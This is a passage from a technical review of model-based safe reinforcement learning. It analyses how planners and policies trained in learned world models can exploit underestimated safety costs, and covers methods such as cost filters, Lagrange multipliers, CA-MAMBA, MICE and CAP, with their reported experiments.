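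Several features keep this last stage close to the data. The rollouts start from recorded situations, and training penalises the policy for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, called the behavioural prior. The policy minimises

½ (average log π over worse-than-expected steps) − ½ (average log π over the other steps) + 0.3 × KL(π ‖ prior),

where log π is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the imagined action, and KL measures how far its action probabilities are from the prior's. If the prior chooses an action half the time, always choosing it adds 0.21 to the loss. If the prior chooses it once in a thousand times, always choosing it adds 2.07. Strange behaviour therefore needs strong support from the imagined returns. Unlike MOPO, this objective has no penalty for the model's uncertainty.

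As another precaution, Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics model in this stage only on sequences sampled at random from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". These make up half of the training mixture, and the other half show a player completing one of the tasks. If players succeed at a task in 10% of the recordings, they succeed in 55% of the mixture, so a dynamics model trained on the mixture might predict success too often. The reward head does learn from the full mixture, which could make it predict too much reward in ambiguous situations.

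Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. Dreamer 4 crafted a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, crafted an iron pickaxe in 11%. Training in imagination consistently improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

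These gains show that much of what the policy learned in the model worked in the real game. The comparison does not isolate the effect of Hafner and colleagues' precautions, because no agent in it trained in imagination without the behavioural prior. The critic could also still be a source of error, because its target at the end of each rollout is its own estimate. This could cause the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found in other offline methods.

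The researchers tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. This is good evidence that the model is accurate under ordinary play, but a person trying to build a wall doesn't search for errors the way an optimiser can. Items in the simulated inventory sometimes became unclear or changed over time. A policy rewarded for obtaining items could benefit from such changes, and comparing its success rates in imagined and real episodes would show whether it does.

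## How the same error works on a learned safety cost

A policy that trains on imagined rewards can learn to repeat behaviour whose reward the reward head overestimates. With a learned safety cost, optimisation can also settle on behaviour whose cost the model underestimates. In a constrained task, the predicted cost may be the only reason to reject a fast but dangerous plan, so a wrong prediction of zero can leave no reason to reject it.

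Agents use a predicted cost in two main ways. A filter rejects plans whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. A weighted penalty subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the predicted reward.

### Filtering plans by predicted cost

The constrained cross-entropy method adds a filter to the search that PETS uses. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to search over policies, and planners also use it to search over action sequences. The version in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper that introduced CAP, differs from the search in PETS in how it picks the elites, the plans that shape the next round of sampling. For a cost limit C and E elites, each round goes as follows:

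1. Add up the predicted cost of each simulated action sequence.
2. Mark a sequence as feasible if its predicted cost is at most C.
3. If at least E sequences are feasible, keep the E feasible ones with the highest predicted reward.
4. Otherwise, keep the E sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

This rule can favour model errors in two ways. When few plans are feasible, the search selects for low predicted cost, which favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. Once many plans are feasible, it selects among them for high reward, which favours any dangerous, high-reward plan wrongly counted as feasible.

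Other versions change the ranking or the predictions. An algorithm in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks candidates by how many limits they break, then by the total amount by which they exceed them, and considers reward only when enough candidates break none. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, used an ensemble to account for the model's uncertainty. On simulated navigation tasks with hazards, their agent learned with far fewer violations than the comparison methods.

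### Putting a price on cost

The weighted penalty usually comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. For a multiplier β of at least 0, the agent maximises

J(π) − β(J_c(π) − C).

The multiplier works like a price. If a shortcut earns 3 more reward than the safe route and has a predicted cost of 1, the agent takes it when β is below 3 and avoids it when β is above 3. The designer doesn't have to choose β, because the agent adjusts it after each episode:

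β ← max(0, β + α(cost of the episode − C)).

The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit, falls while the agent stays below it, and never becomes negative. The step size α sets how quickly the weight changes.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compared filters and weights in a task where the planner knew the constraints exactly. A point had to reach a goal at the end of a lane, but a forbidden region blocked the lane, so the point could reach the goal only by breaking one of two rules. The constrained cross-entropy method obeyed both rules in all 40 runs and never reached the goal, because standing still satisfied both. A planner that gave both rules the same weight always reached the goal, but broke the more important rule in 31 runs. With separately tuned weights, the planner reached the goal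 and kept the more important rule in every run. The paper's own method, which applies the filters in order of priority, did the same.

These planners failed because of their decision rules, with no learned quantity involved. An error in a learned cost can affect a filter and a weighted penalty in much the same way.

### Six missed hazards among 1,000 plans

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 plans, 700 safe and 300 unsafe, and predicts every reward exactly. Rewards in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 10 for safe plans and 13 for unsafe ones, because the hazards are also shortcuts. The cost head passes all the safe plans and wrongly passes 2% of the unsafe ones. It classifies 994 of the 1,000 plans correctly, and six of the 706 plans that pass are unsafe.

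On average, the best of the 700 safe plans has a reward of about 13.1 and the best of the six missed hazards has about 14.3, so the planner picks an unsafe plan about 94% of the time. If unsafe plans had no higher rewards than safe ones, all 706 plans would be equally likely to come first, and the planner would pick an unsafe one 6 times in 706, or less than 1% of the time.

| Average extra reward of an unsafe plan | Chance of an unsafe choice, six missed hazards | The same, one missed hazard |
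|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 56% | 14% |
| 3 | 94% | 45% |

A cost head's average accuracy therefore doesn't limit the violation rate when hazards are also shortcuts. Even a head that is right about 999 plans out of 1,000 would leave the planner with a 45% chance of choosing one it got wrong, because the planner looks for the plan with the highest reward, while accuracy counts every plan equally. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

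In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good plans, one plan won because of a lucky error in its predicted reward. Here the reward predictions are perfect, so the unsafe plan delivers the reward that the planner expected, and checking the return gap would not reveal the problem.

A Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. Suppose each unsafe plan has a true cost of 1 and the multiplier β is 10. The unsafe plans that the cost head detects drop to an average score of 3, too low to be selected, but the ones it misses keep their full reward, so the same 706 plans can still rank first. A smaller multiplier is worse. At β = 2, the 294 detected plans still average 11, and the best of them scores about 13.9, which is often higher than any safe plan's score.

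A bigger search also makes a missed hazard more likely. If the head has a 2% chance of missing each unsafe plan, and a planner draws 100 plans of which 30 are unsafe, the chance that the head misses at least one is 45%. With 1,000 plans, 300 of them unsafe, the chance is 99.8%.

The constrained cross-entropy method is somewhat less exposed than a planner that executes its single best plan, because it outputs the mean of its sampling distribution. But if it kept 50 elites from the 706 plans, five or six of them would usually be missed hazards, raising the share of missed hazards from under 1% to about 11% in one round.

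The example treats misses as independent, but they can cluster in one kind of situation. A head with a 2% miss rate might detect every collision in a warehouse except those beside a glass door. The planner's routes would then be safe until a shortcut led past the door.

### An exact formula for the cost gap

A missed hazard can come from the cost head or from the dynamics model. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give a formula that separates the two. They developed it for CA-MAMBA, which adds a cost head to a world model for teams of agents. The agents train their policy on imagined reward and cost, much as Dreamer does, and a single Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost for the whole team.

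Run the same policy from the same starting states for H steps, once in the real environment and once in the model. Let ĉ be the predicted cost of a step and V̂(s) the model's prediction of the total cost from state s over the remaining steps. The cost gap is then exactly

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = Σₜ γᵗ [B_c(t) + γB_V(t)], for t = 0 to H − 1,

where

B_c(t) = the average of c − ĉ at step t, and

B_V(t) = the average of V̂(real next state) − V̂(predicted next state) at step t.

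B_c is the bias of the cost head, and B_V is the bias in predicting where the system goes, measured by its effect on the remaining cost. Both are averages over the states and actions that really occur when the policy runs.

Like the derivation behind MOPO, the proof switches between the model and the real environment one step at a time and adds up the changes. Each switch here replaces a predicted cost as well as a predicted state, so the formula has two terms.

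Suppose the robot drives onto the oil. The model predicts normal grip and a clear aisle ahead, so it predicts no further cost. In reality the robot is sliding towards a shelf. If the model would predict a collision from that sliding state, the step adds 1 to B_V, ignoring discounting. If the cost head assigns no cost to collisions, V̂ is zero in both states and the dynamics error adds nothing to B_V. The collision then adds to B_c when it happens.

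MOPO's formula averages over imagined rollouts and uses the true value function, which is unknown. Shmueli and Shperberg's formula uses the model's cost predictions along real trajectories, so researchers can estimate its terms from real episodes. But those episodes have to come from the policy being evaluated, which may be unsafe to run. The formula also describes averages, so false alarms in one place can cancel missed hazards in another and leave a gap of zero.

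### Measured cost gaps in CA-MAMBA

Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA on battles in the video game StarCraft and on simulated robots. In StarCraft, the cost rises by 1 for each allied unit lost, and usually by 1 for each surviving ally if the battle ends with enemies still alive. The robots incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit.

In 17 of 18 training runs, the model predicted a lower cost than the real one over 14 steps, the length of the imagined rollouts. In a battle between two groups of eight marines, with a limit of zero casualties, the real cost averaged 1.08 and the imagined cost 0.73, about a third less. On Half Cheetah with a cost limit of 25 per episode, the imagined cost was on average 35% below the real cost, but the gap ranged from 4% to 68% over three runs.

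The cost head explains little of the shortfall. In the marine battle, its average bias was under 1% of the real cost. The next-state predictions were biased in a direction that would help explain the shortfall, since the estimated future cost was 0.063 lower after a predicted step than after a real one. Over 14 steps this would add up to about 0.8, more than twice the measured gap. The estimate relies on a cost critic, which also counts costs after the 14 steps, so it supports the direction of the bias but not its size. On Half Cheetah, the estimated terms account for only about a tenth of the gap.

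The policy trains to reduce imagined cost, so we would expect shortfalls like these if it exploited the model. But another set of marine battles suggests that exploitation is not the whole explanation. In those battles, the next-state bias was also positive when the weight on cost was fixed at zero, which gave the policy no reason to seek out underestimated costs as such. The bias was roughly 3% of the critic's predicted cost at a weight of 0 and 5% at a weight of 1. The increase might reflect some exploitation, but the two policies also fought differently and so met different states.

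Shmueli and Shperberg also derive a safety margin from the formula. Let ε_c be a limit on the cost head's average bias at any step, ε_P a limit on the average total variation distance between real and predicted next states, and c_max the range of possible costs. With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, the cost gap is at most

13.1ε_c + 83.2c_max ε_P.

A policy whose imagined cost is below the limit by this margin would be safe on average over those 14 steps. But once ε_P exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap a model could produce. The training logs were only enough to bound each agent's dynamics error below about 0.7, so the margin was useless in practice.

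### Which price works

Shmueli and Shperberg couldn't correct for the model's bias, so they set the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. The policy still uses the model to learn how to reduce cost, but the real cost determines how much weight cost reduction gets. They compared several ways of setting the multiplier in the marine battle, with a limit of zero casualties and three runs for each.

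| How the price was set | Final price β | Cost per battle | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A price of 1 cut the cost by two thirds compared with a price of 0, so the cost predictions contain useful information. But in this battle, safety also helps the agent win, because marines that survive can keep shooting. Half Cheetah is a harder test, because running faster earns more reward but breaks the speed limit. There, a price of 1 cut the average cost from over 400 to under 3 and the average reward from about 2,600 to about 2,000.

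With a penalty weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat. Almost every battle ran out of time, and they incurred the full cost for all eight survivors. They did the same when a faster-reacting rule raised the weight above 8 within the first 600 steps. The usual rule reacted too slowly, because its step size was so small that a battle exceeding the limit by 5 raised the weight by only 0.0002. None of the rules kept the cost within the limit.

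If the model underpredicts cost, a multiplier that follows imagined cost should be too low. The results suggest this but don't establish it. In the marine battle, the difference between costs of 2.49 and 2.05 is within the variation between runs. On Half Cheetah with a limit of 25, the average cost was 87 when the multiplier followed imagined cost and 17 when it followed real cost, but the three imagined-cost runs varied widely and one met the limit. Imagined cost is also discounted and can start partway through an episode, so it may be lower than the cost of a whole episode even if the model is perfect.

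CA-MAMBA needed much less real experience than model-free methods. After 100,000 steps, it had a lower cost than two of them in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit, and won more often in 22. In the median case, the stronger model-free method needed about 20 times as many steps to match it. But CA-MAMBA met only five of the 12 limits above zero and none of the zero-casualty limits. With 50 times as much experience, the stronger model-free method had a lower cost and a higher win rate than CA-MAMBA in 18 of the 24 combinations.

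### Underestimated cost in model-free agents

The formula for the cost gap stops at the end of the imagined rollout. Agents like CA-MAMBA then add a cost critic's estimate of everything that follows, which is a third source of error. For a 14-step rollout, Shmueli and Shperberg show that this adds

γ¹⁴ × the average of (real remaining cost − the critic's estimate)

to the gap. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.87, so a critic that underestimates the remaining cost by 10 makes the total prediction 8.7 too low.

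*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error in two model-free methods. CPO (constrained policy optimization) makes small policy updates that are meant to respect the cost limit. PID Lagrangian sets a Lagrange multiplier from the current violation, its running total and its rate of change. The researchers calculated the current policy's true cost by averaging over 1,000 episodes and compared it with the cost critic's estimate. They report that both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments.

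Their explanation is the optimizer's curse in reverse. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate that cost, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. The effect is similar in agents that train a separate policy, because each update that lowers the estimated cost also favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

CPO and PID Lagrangian have no world model and get the cost of every step from the environment, so the error must lie in the critic. Sims and colleagues traced a similar reward failure to the critic. Improving the world model or the cost head would not remove this source of missed hazards.

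Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states near them. Before scaling, the extra cost is the square root of a sum over the ten nearest remembered states, each of which contributes

ξ / (distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.

A remembered state at distance 0 contributes 1, and one at distance 0.1 contributes 0.09. The agent adjusts the weight of this extra cost based on how far its recent estimates were from the actual costs.

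On simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE brought the estimation error close to zero. It also greatly reduced violations during training, with returns similar to those of earlier methods. But the extra cost also directly discourages the agent from going near past accidents, so the drop in violations doesn't show how many of them the critic's bias had caused. Adding a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate worked less well. Returns fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Extra caution near known hazards seems to help more than extra caution everywhere, but the memory contains only hazards the agent has already met.

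### How cost errors differ from reward errors

Safety costs are often rare and binary. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their agent on sparse signals that only indicate whether a violation has occurred. If one step in 1,000 is a collision, a head that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. If the model can't distinguish collisions from near misses, and 3% of these cases are collisions, a head that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0.03 for all of them. A filter that rejects only steps with a predicted cost above 0.5 would then accept them all, including the collisions.

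An average bias near zero can also hide this problem. In the marine battle, the real cost was about 0.083 per step. A cost head that always predicted 0.083 would have no average bias but would be useless for choosing actions. The experiments with different penalty weights show that CA-MAMBA's cost head was much better than this, but Shmueli and Shperberg state that they did not measure how often it predicted the steps on which a unit was lost.

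The agent also discovers the two kinds of error differently. When the reward head overrates a plan, the agent tries it, has a poor episode and retrains on the result. The agent can discover that the cost head missed a hazard only through a violation, because the shortcut is as fast as predicted and so the reward doesn't reveal the mistake. A violation may be harmless, such as a robot briefly exceeding a speed limit in simulation, or irreversible, such as the loss of a unit. A safe plan that the cost head wrongly rejects can stay rejected indefinitely, like any good plan that a model undervalues.

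A model-based method needs less real experience, but it can still exceed safety limits while it learns. On a task with a four-legged robot, CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 over a million steps, while MACPO, a model-free method, accumulated about 93,000 over ten million. But over the first million steps, CA-MAMBA exceeded its limits by a total of about 14,500, and MACPO by almost nothing. The robot trained with MACPO had barely learned to move by then, so it rarely went too fast.

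A higher price can't correct a predicted cost of zero. Shmueli and Shperberg prove this for a problem with one decision and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model has no data on the hazard and predicts zero cost for both. The unsafe action therefore scores

1 − β × 0 = 1

at any price, while the safe action scores 0. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action, each violation raises β, and β grows without limit while the behaviour stays the same.

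The constructed problem suggests that a trained agent would get stuck in this way, but none of the experiments described here showed it happening. In CA-MAMBA's robot runs with a limit of 25, where the cost predictions were accurate on average, the penalty weight rose when costs exceeded the limit and brought them back down.

Retraining on violations can correct the error. CA-MAMBA stores every real episode and trains its world model on the stored data, so the hazard is missing from the data only until the first violation. Suppose β has already risen to 10. As soon as the cost head predicts more than 0.1 for the unsafe action, that action's score falls below zero and the agent switches to the safe one. However, with a cost limit of zero, β never comes down, because no episode can have a cost below the limit. If β stays too high, the agent may become as timid in other situations as the marines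 that refused to fight.

Retraining may also work slowly, or its effect may fade. A single violation among 100,000 recorded steps has little influence on a network that trains on all of them equally. Once the agent avoids the hazard, new data contain no examples of it, and the cost head may forget what it learned. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents forgot dangerous states and periodically returned to them. Retraining can't help if the latent state doesn't distinguish a hazard from a safe situation. It also always comes after at least one violation, whereas CAP is meant to prevent the first one by raising the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain.

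## CAP (2021): raising the predicted cost where the model is uncertain

CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty) adds a cost to every predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty about that step. A plan that crosses an unfamiliar patch of oil can then exceed the cost limit even if the model predicts no collision. CAP builds on planners that combine PETS with a cost filter, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, which judges each plan by the worst prediction in an ensemble.

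### Judging a plan by its worst predicted cost

In Liu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot drives to a goal past hazard zones and loose vases. The environment returns a cost of 1 whenever the robot enters a hazard or touches a vase. The agent has no formula for the constraint and must learn both the dynamics and the cost from its own driving.

Liu and colleagues learned the cost with LightGBM, a classifier that combines hundreds of small decision trees, because it handles data in which unsafe steps are rare fairly well. They also stored safe and unsafe steps separately so that they could cap the ratio of safe to unsafe steps in training. With a cap of ten to one, a classifier that labeled every training step safe would be wrong on 9% of them. Rebalancing probably makes the classifier label too many states unsafe, but that is less dangerous than labeling unsafe states safe.

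Four or five networks predict the dynamics. For a plan of eight steps, the planner follows each network's predictions separately, averages the predicted rewards, and takes the highest predicted cost at each step:

cost of the plan = Σₜ 0.4ᵗ × (highest cost that any network predicts at step t).

If one network in five predicts that the robot will clip a hazard, this rule gives that step a cost of 1, whereas averaging would give it 0.2. The discount of 0.4 matters when every plan breaks the constraint and the search falls back on the plans with the lowest cost. A violation on the next step counts for 1, and violations on all seven later steps together count for 0.67. The planner therefore postpones the violation, and may find a way to avoid it when it replans.

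Liu and colleagues compared this planner, which filters out plans predicted to break the constraint, with a version that gives those plans a large penalty instead. Over the first 10,000 training steps, their planner broke the constraint between 7 and 231 times, depending on the task, and the penalty version between 104 and 746 times. They attribute the difference to which plans each version keeps near a hazard. In each round, the search samples 500 plans and keeps up to 12 of the best. If only four are safe, the filter keeps just those four, while the penalty version also keeps eight unsafe plans, which pull the next round of sampling towards the hazard.

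Both planners used the same dynamics model, classifier and method of sampling trajectories, so the comparison is evidence for filters over penalties, but it doesn't test the worst-case rule. That rule also helps only if some network predicts a state that the classifier labels as unsafe. If the networks' predictions of where the robot will end up on the oil differ widely, but none of them places it against a shelf, the worst predicted cost is still zero, whereas CAP would raise the predicted cost because the predictions differ.

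### From model error to an inflated cost

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives the extra cost in the same way as MOPO's reward penalty, with the policy's real expected future cost in place of its expected return. If no step costs more than c_max, one wrongly predicted transition can hide a future cost of at most c_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. Suppose u(s, a) is never smaller than that distance. Adding up the transitions along imagined rollouts then gives

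J_c(π) ≤ the imagined cost of π when each step costs c(s, a) + κu(s, a), with κ = γc_max/(1 − γ).

If a policy keeps this inflated cost within the limit C, its real cost is also within C. The paper calls the underlying result a cost simulation lemma and states it for a broader family of distances.

The lemma assumes that the cost function c is known, so it covers only errors in the dynamics. If a cost head assigns no cost to hitting a glass door, and the model predicts exactly how the robot will hit it, the lemma adds nothing to the predicted cost.

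The bound is as conservative as MOPO's. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a constant model error of 1% adds 99 to the predicted cost over the whole horizon, and the largest possible cost is 100. The error would have to be around 0.1% to keep this addition below 10.

### How much data the guarantee needs

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the agent can estimate each transition probability by counting. Let n(s, a) be the number of times it has tried action a in state s, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and K the number of training rounds. If

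u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n(s, a)) × ln(4K|S||A|/δ) ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that satisfies the inflated constraint during training is safe in the real environment. The factor K comes from dividing the permitted chance of failure equally among the rounds. It costs little, because it sits inside a logarithm.

The paper's test problem is a grid of 64 cells with four possible moves. For 30 rounds and 95% confidence, the formula gives u ≈ √(107/n). Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative for a move until the agent has tried it more than 107 times from the same cell. The experiment collected 500 steps per round, or 15,000 in total, an average of 59 for each combination of cell and move.

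The paper acknowledges that with the theoretical penalty, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. In practice it uses a penalty of κ/√n, with κ adjustable. In the grid, the theoretical value of κ would be about 1,000 if the cost per step can be as high as 1. The program instead starts from a value such as 10 and halves it until the problem has a solution.

### Adjusting the penalty after each episode

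CAP then adjusts κ according to the real cost of each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − C)).

The same rule sets a Lagrange multiplier, but κ multiplies the uncertainty, whereas a Lagrange multiplier multiplies the predicted cost. If the model misses a hazard and predicts a cost of 0, a Lagrange multiplier leaves that cost at 0. But if the uncertainty there is 0.2 and a filter rejects steps with a cost above 1, CAP rejects the hazard once κ passes 5.

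The controller learns that κ is too low only when a violation occurs, so preventing the first violation depends on κ's starting value. Like a Lagrange multiplier, κ never falls when the cost limit is zero.

For continuous tasks, CAP uses the constrained cross-entropy method with a learned cost network. On Half Cheetah, it uses MOPO's uncertainty estimate, which is the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble. For camera images, it uses the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state. When the cost is binary, CAP adds the uncertainty to the cost network's output before applying the threshold. For example, a predicted 10% chance of a skid corresponds to an output of −2.2, so an uncertainty term above 2.2 raises the sum above zero and CAP counts the step as a skid. This can correct some of the cost network's mistakes, but only where the dynamics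 are also uncertain.

### Results in 100 random gridworlds

Each gridworld had randomly generated rewards and costs, and each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. A linear program found the best policy in the learned model, so search errors couldn't affect the result. With κ = 0, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit. Fixed κ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 reduced this to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7. CAP had no violations in any of the 100 grids, and its final return of 0.494 was close to the 0.50 reached with κ = 0.

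The paper presents this as confirmation of its guarantee, but the penalties were far smaller than the guarantee requires. CAP also used information that the fixed settings did not, since its controller responds to the real cost of each policy. According to an appendix, CAP's first policy may break the constraint, which would explain why its return was initially above the best safe return. This is hard to reconcile with zero violations unless the count leaves out the first policy.

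### Half Cheetah and Car-Racing

On Half Cheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, and the limit of 152 is half the average for an unconstrained expert. The table compares CAP with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with an added Lagrange multiplier) and FOCOPS. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Method | Real steps | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
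| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |

CAP reached a similar return with a tenth of the experience and a much lower rate of violations. After 100,000 steps, the model-free methods also had no violations, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

Car-Racing is harder. The agent sees only images, each step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the limit is zero. After 200,000 steps, CAP had a return of 21.7 and an average cost of 0.4 per episode. It had violated the limit in 93 of 200 episodes. FOCOPS needed a million steps to reach a return of 23.4 and violated the limit in 581 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which learned to stand still, violated it in 101.

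### Too little and too much pessimism

The paper also ran both tasks with κ fixed. The top row shows the same search with no cost constraint.

| Penalty weight κ | Half Cheetah: return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes (of 100) | Car-Racing: return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2,331 | 344 | 79 | 40.3 | 202 | 194 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
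| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive (CAP) | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

At κ = 10 the agents barely learned either task. At κ = 0.1 they earned more reward than with no penalty, though the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The gain may have come from the planner staying in states where the model's reward predictions were also reliable.

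CAP offered a better compromise, with more return than κ = 1 and fewer violations than κ = 0.1, but it did not have the fewest violations on either task. The starting value of κ explains part of this. On Half Cheetah, κ started at 1, which never broke the limit when held fixed, and the controller could then lower it. On Car-Racing, κ started at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.01. The Adam optimiser changes κ by at most about the learning rate in each update, so κ would have needed around 90 episodes to reach 1.

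### Do the κ = 0 runs show exploitation?

Setting κ to zero removes only the penalty, so this comparison comes closest among these experiments to a controlled test of whether planners exploit errors in predicted cost. The penalty clearly mattered on Half Cheetah. Without it, the agent broke the limit in 80 episodes, and its final cost was 30% too high.

But a planner can break a limit without exploiting the model. Faster plans earn more reward, so the best permitted plan usually has a predicted cost right at the limit. If the model overestimates cost as often as it underestimates it, the real cost will exceed the limit about half the time. In the gridworlds, κ = 0 led to violations in about a third of the rounds, and the average final cost was 0.0965, below the limit of 0.1. These figures give no sign of a large systematic underestimate.

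The Half Cheetah result suggests a bias toward underestimating cost. Selection could have caused it, because the filter lets through plans whose cost the model underestimates. The model may also have underpredicted the speed of any new, faster gait, whichever plan the search chose. The cost network could have been biased too. Another possible cause is that the planner looked only 30 steps ahead, while the cost limit covered the whole episode. The paper reports real costs but not the matching predictions, so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

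It would help to compare the gap for chosen plans with the gap for plans drawn at random from the same states, since selection should make the gap larger for chosen plans. A fixed safety margin would also be a useful control, because any positive addition to the predicted cost slows the robot down. Planning for a limit of about 117 instead of 152 might also have removed much of the overshoot. The experiments don't show how much CAP gains by concentrating its caution where the model is uncertain.

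### An independent run with a known cost function

*Model-based Algorithms*, a benchmark from the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, tested these planners on two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 1 per episode, training each agent for a million steps. The CAP code in OmniSafe (2023) calculates the cost of each predicted observation with a function supplied by the task, so there is no cost head that could introduce errors.

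| Planner | Car robot: reward | Cost | Point robot: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS, no constraint | 33.1 | 61.2 | 27.7 | 49.2 |
| Constrained cross-entropy method | 27.6 | 1.03 | 25.0 | 1.87 |
| Liu and colleagues' planner | 29.1 | 1.02 | 25.4 | 2.46 |
| CAP | 23.3 | 0.48 | 9.5 | 0.64 |

The cost filter alone removed more than 95% of the cost. CAP was the only planner in the table to stay below the limit on both tasks, but it lost more than half of the reward on the point robot, and its results varied widely between runs. Judging plans by their worst predicted cost had no visible advantage over constraining the expected cost, as Wen and Topcu do. SafeLOOP, a planner combined with off-policy learning, had lower costs than CAP and earned a reward of 22.9 on the point robot, so CAP's heavy loss of reward there was avoidable.

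### The same penalty on real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to policies that train in a hand-built simulator and then run on a real robot. It varies the simulator's physical parameters at random and adds λ times the variance of the predicted next states to the cost. Its bound resembles CAP's, but measures model error with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the predicted and real states are. A small error in position therefore adds only a small penalty if the future cost changes smoothly with the state.

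They tested a remote-controlled race car in five trials and a four-legged robot in ten. Policies trained on the varied simulators without the penalty met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. With the penalty, both robots stayed within the limit. The race car also performed better, because the unpenalised policy often overshot its target. These results are direct evidence of a gap between simulated and real costs that a penalty for uncertainty can cover. As with CAP, they don't show whether training had favoured policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

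The guarantee holds only if λ times the variance is at least as large as the penalty in the bound. That penalty depends on how far the simulated versions are from the real robot, which is unknown. If all the simulated versions leave out the same physical effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

CAP has the same weakness. If u is zero at a hazard, κu is zero for any κ. If u is too small there, κ has to rise, and the same κ applies to every situation. Suppose u is 0.01 on the oil and 0.1 in a harmless but unfamiliar aisle. Adding 0.5 to the predicted cost of the oil requires κ = 50, which adds 5 to the predicted cost of the aisle.

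In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested several uncertainty estimates, including the one CAP uses on Half Cheetah, against real model errors. They trained policies without a penalty in a learned model and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined state and action in the true simulator and compared its next state with the model's.

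On Half Cheetah, CAP's uncertainty estimate had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the model's error on recordings from unfamiliar policies, but only 0.58 on rollouts from the exploitative policies, where an agent most needs a reliable estimate. On Hopper, the two correlations were similar (0.71 and 0.73). A measure that combines predicted noise with disagreement among the networks had slightly higher correlations on both robots, but its correlation also fell on Half Cheetah, from 0.82 to 0.61.

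Lu and colleagues also found that the estimated uncertainty could be low far from the training data. This is not always a fault, because a model can still be accurate there. But they measured errors in the predicted next state, and even a small error of that kind can make the difference between a robot touching a shelf and missing it.

Their exploitative policies were trained without a penalty, so training did not steer them toward places where the estimate was too low. CAP's filter does steer its planner toward such places, because a fast plan passes only if its predicted cost and its uncertainty are both low.

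## LAMBDA (2022) and SafeDreamer (2023): cost heads in Dreamer-style agents

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer add a cost head, which learns to predict safety costs, to Dreamer, which can train a policy entirely in imagined rollouts. The agent sees only camera images and has to learn from them what counts as a hazard. If the cost head misses a hazard, the policy can learn to run into it repeatedly.

### LAMBDA: the highest cost among five sampled models

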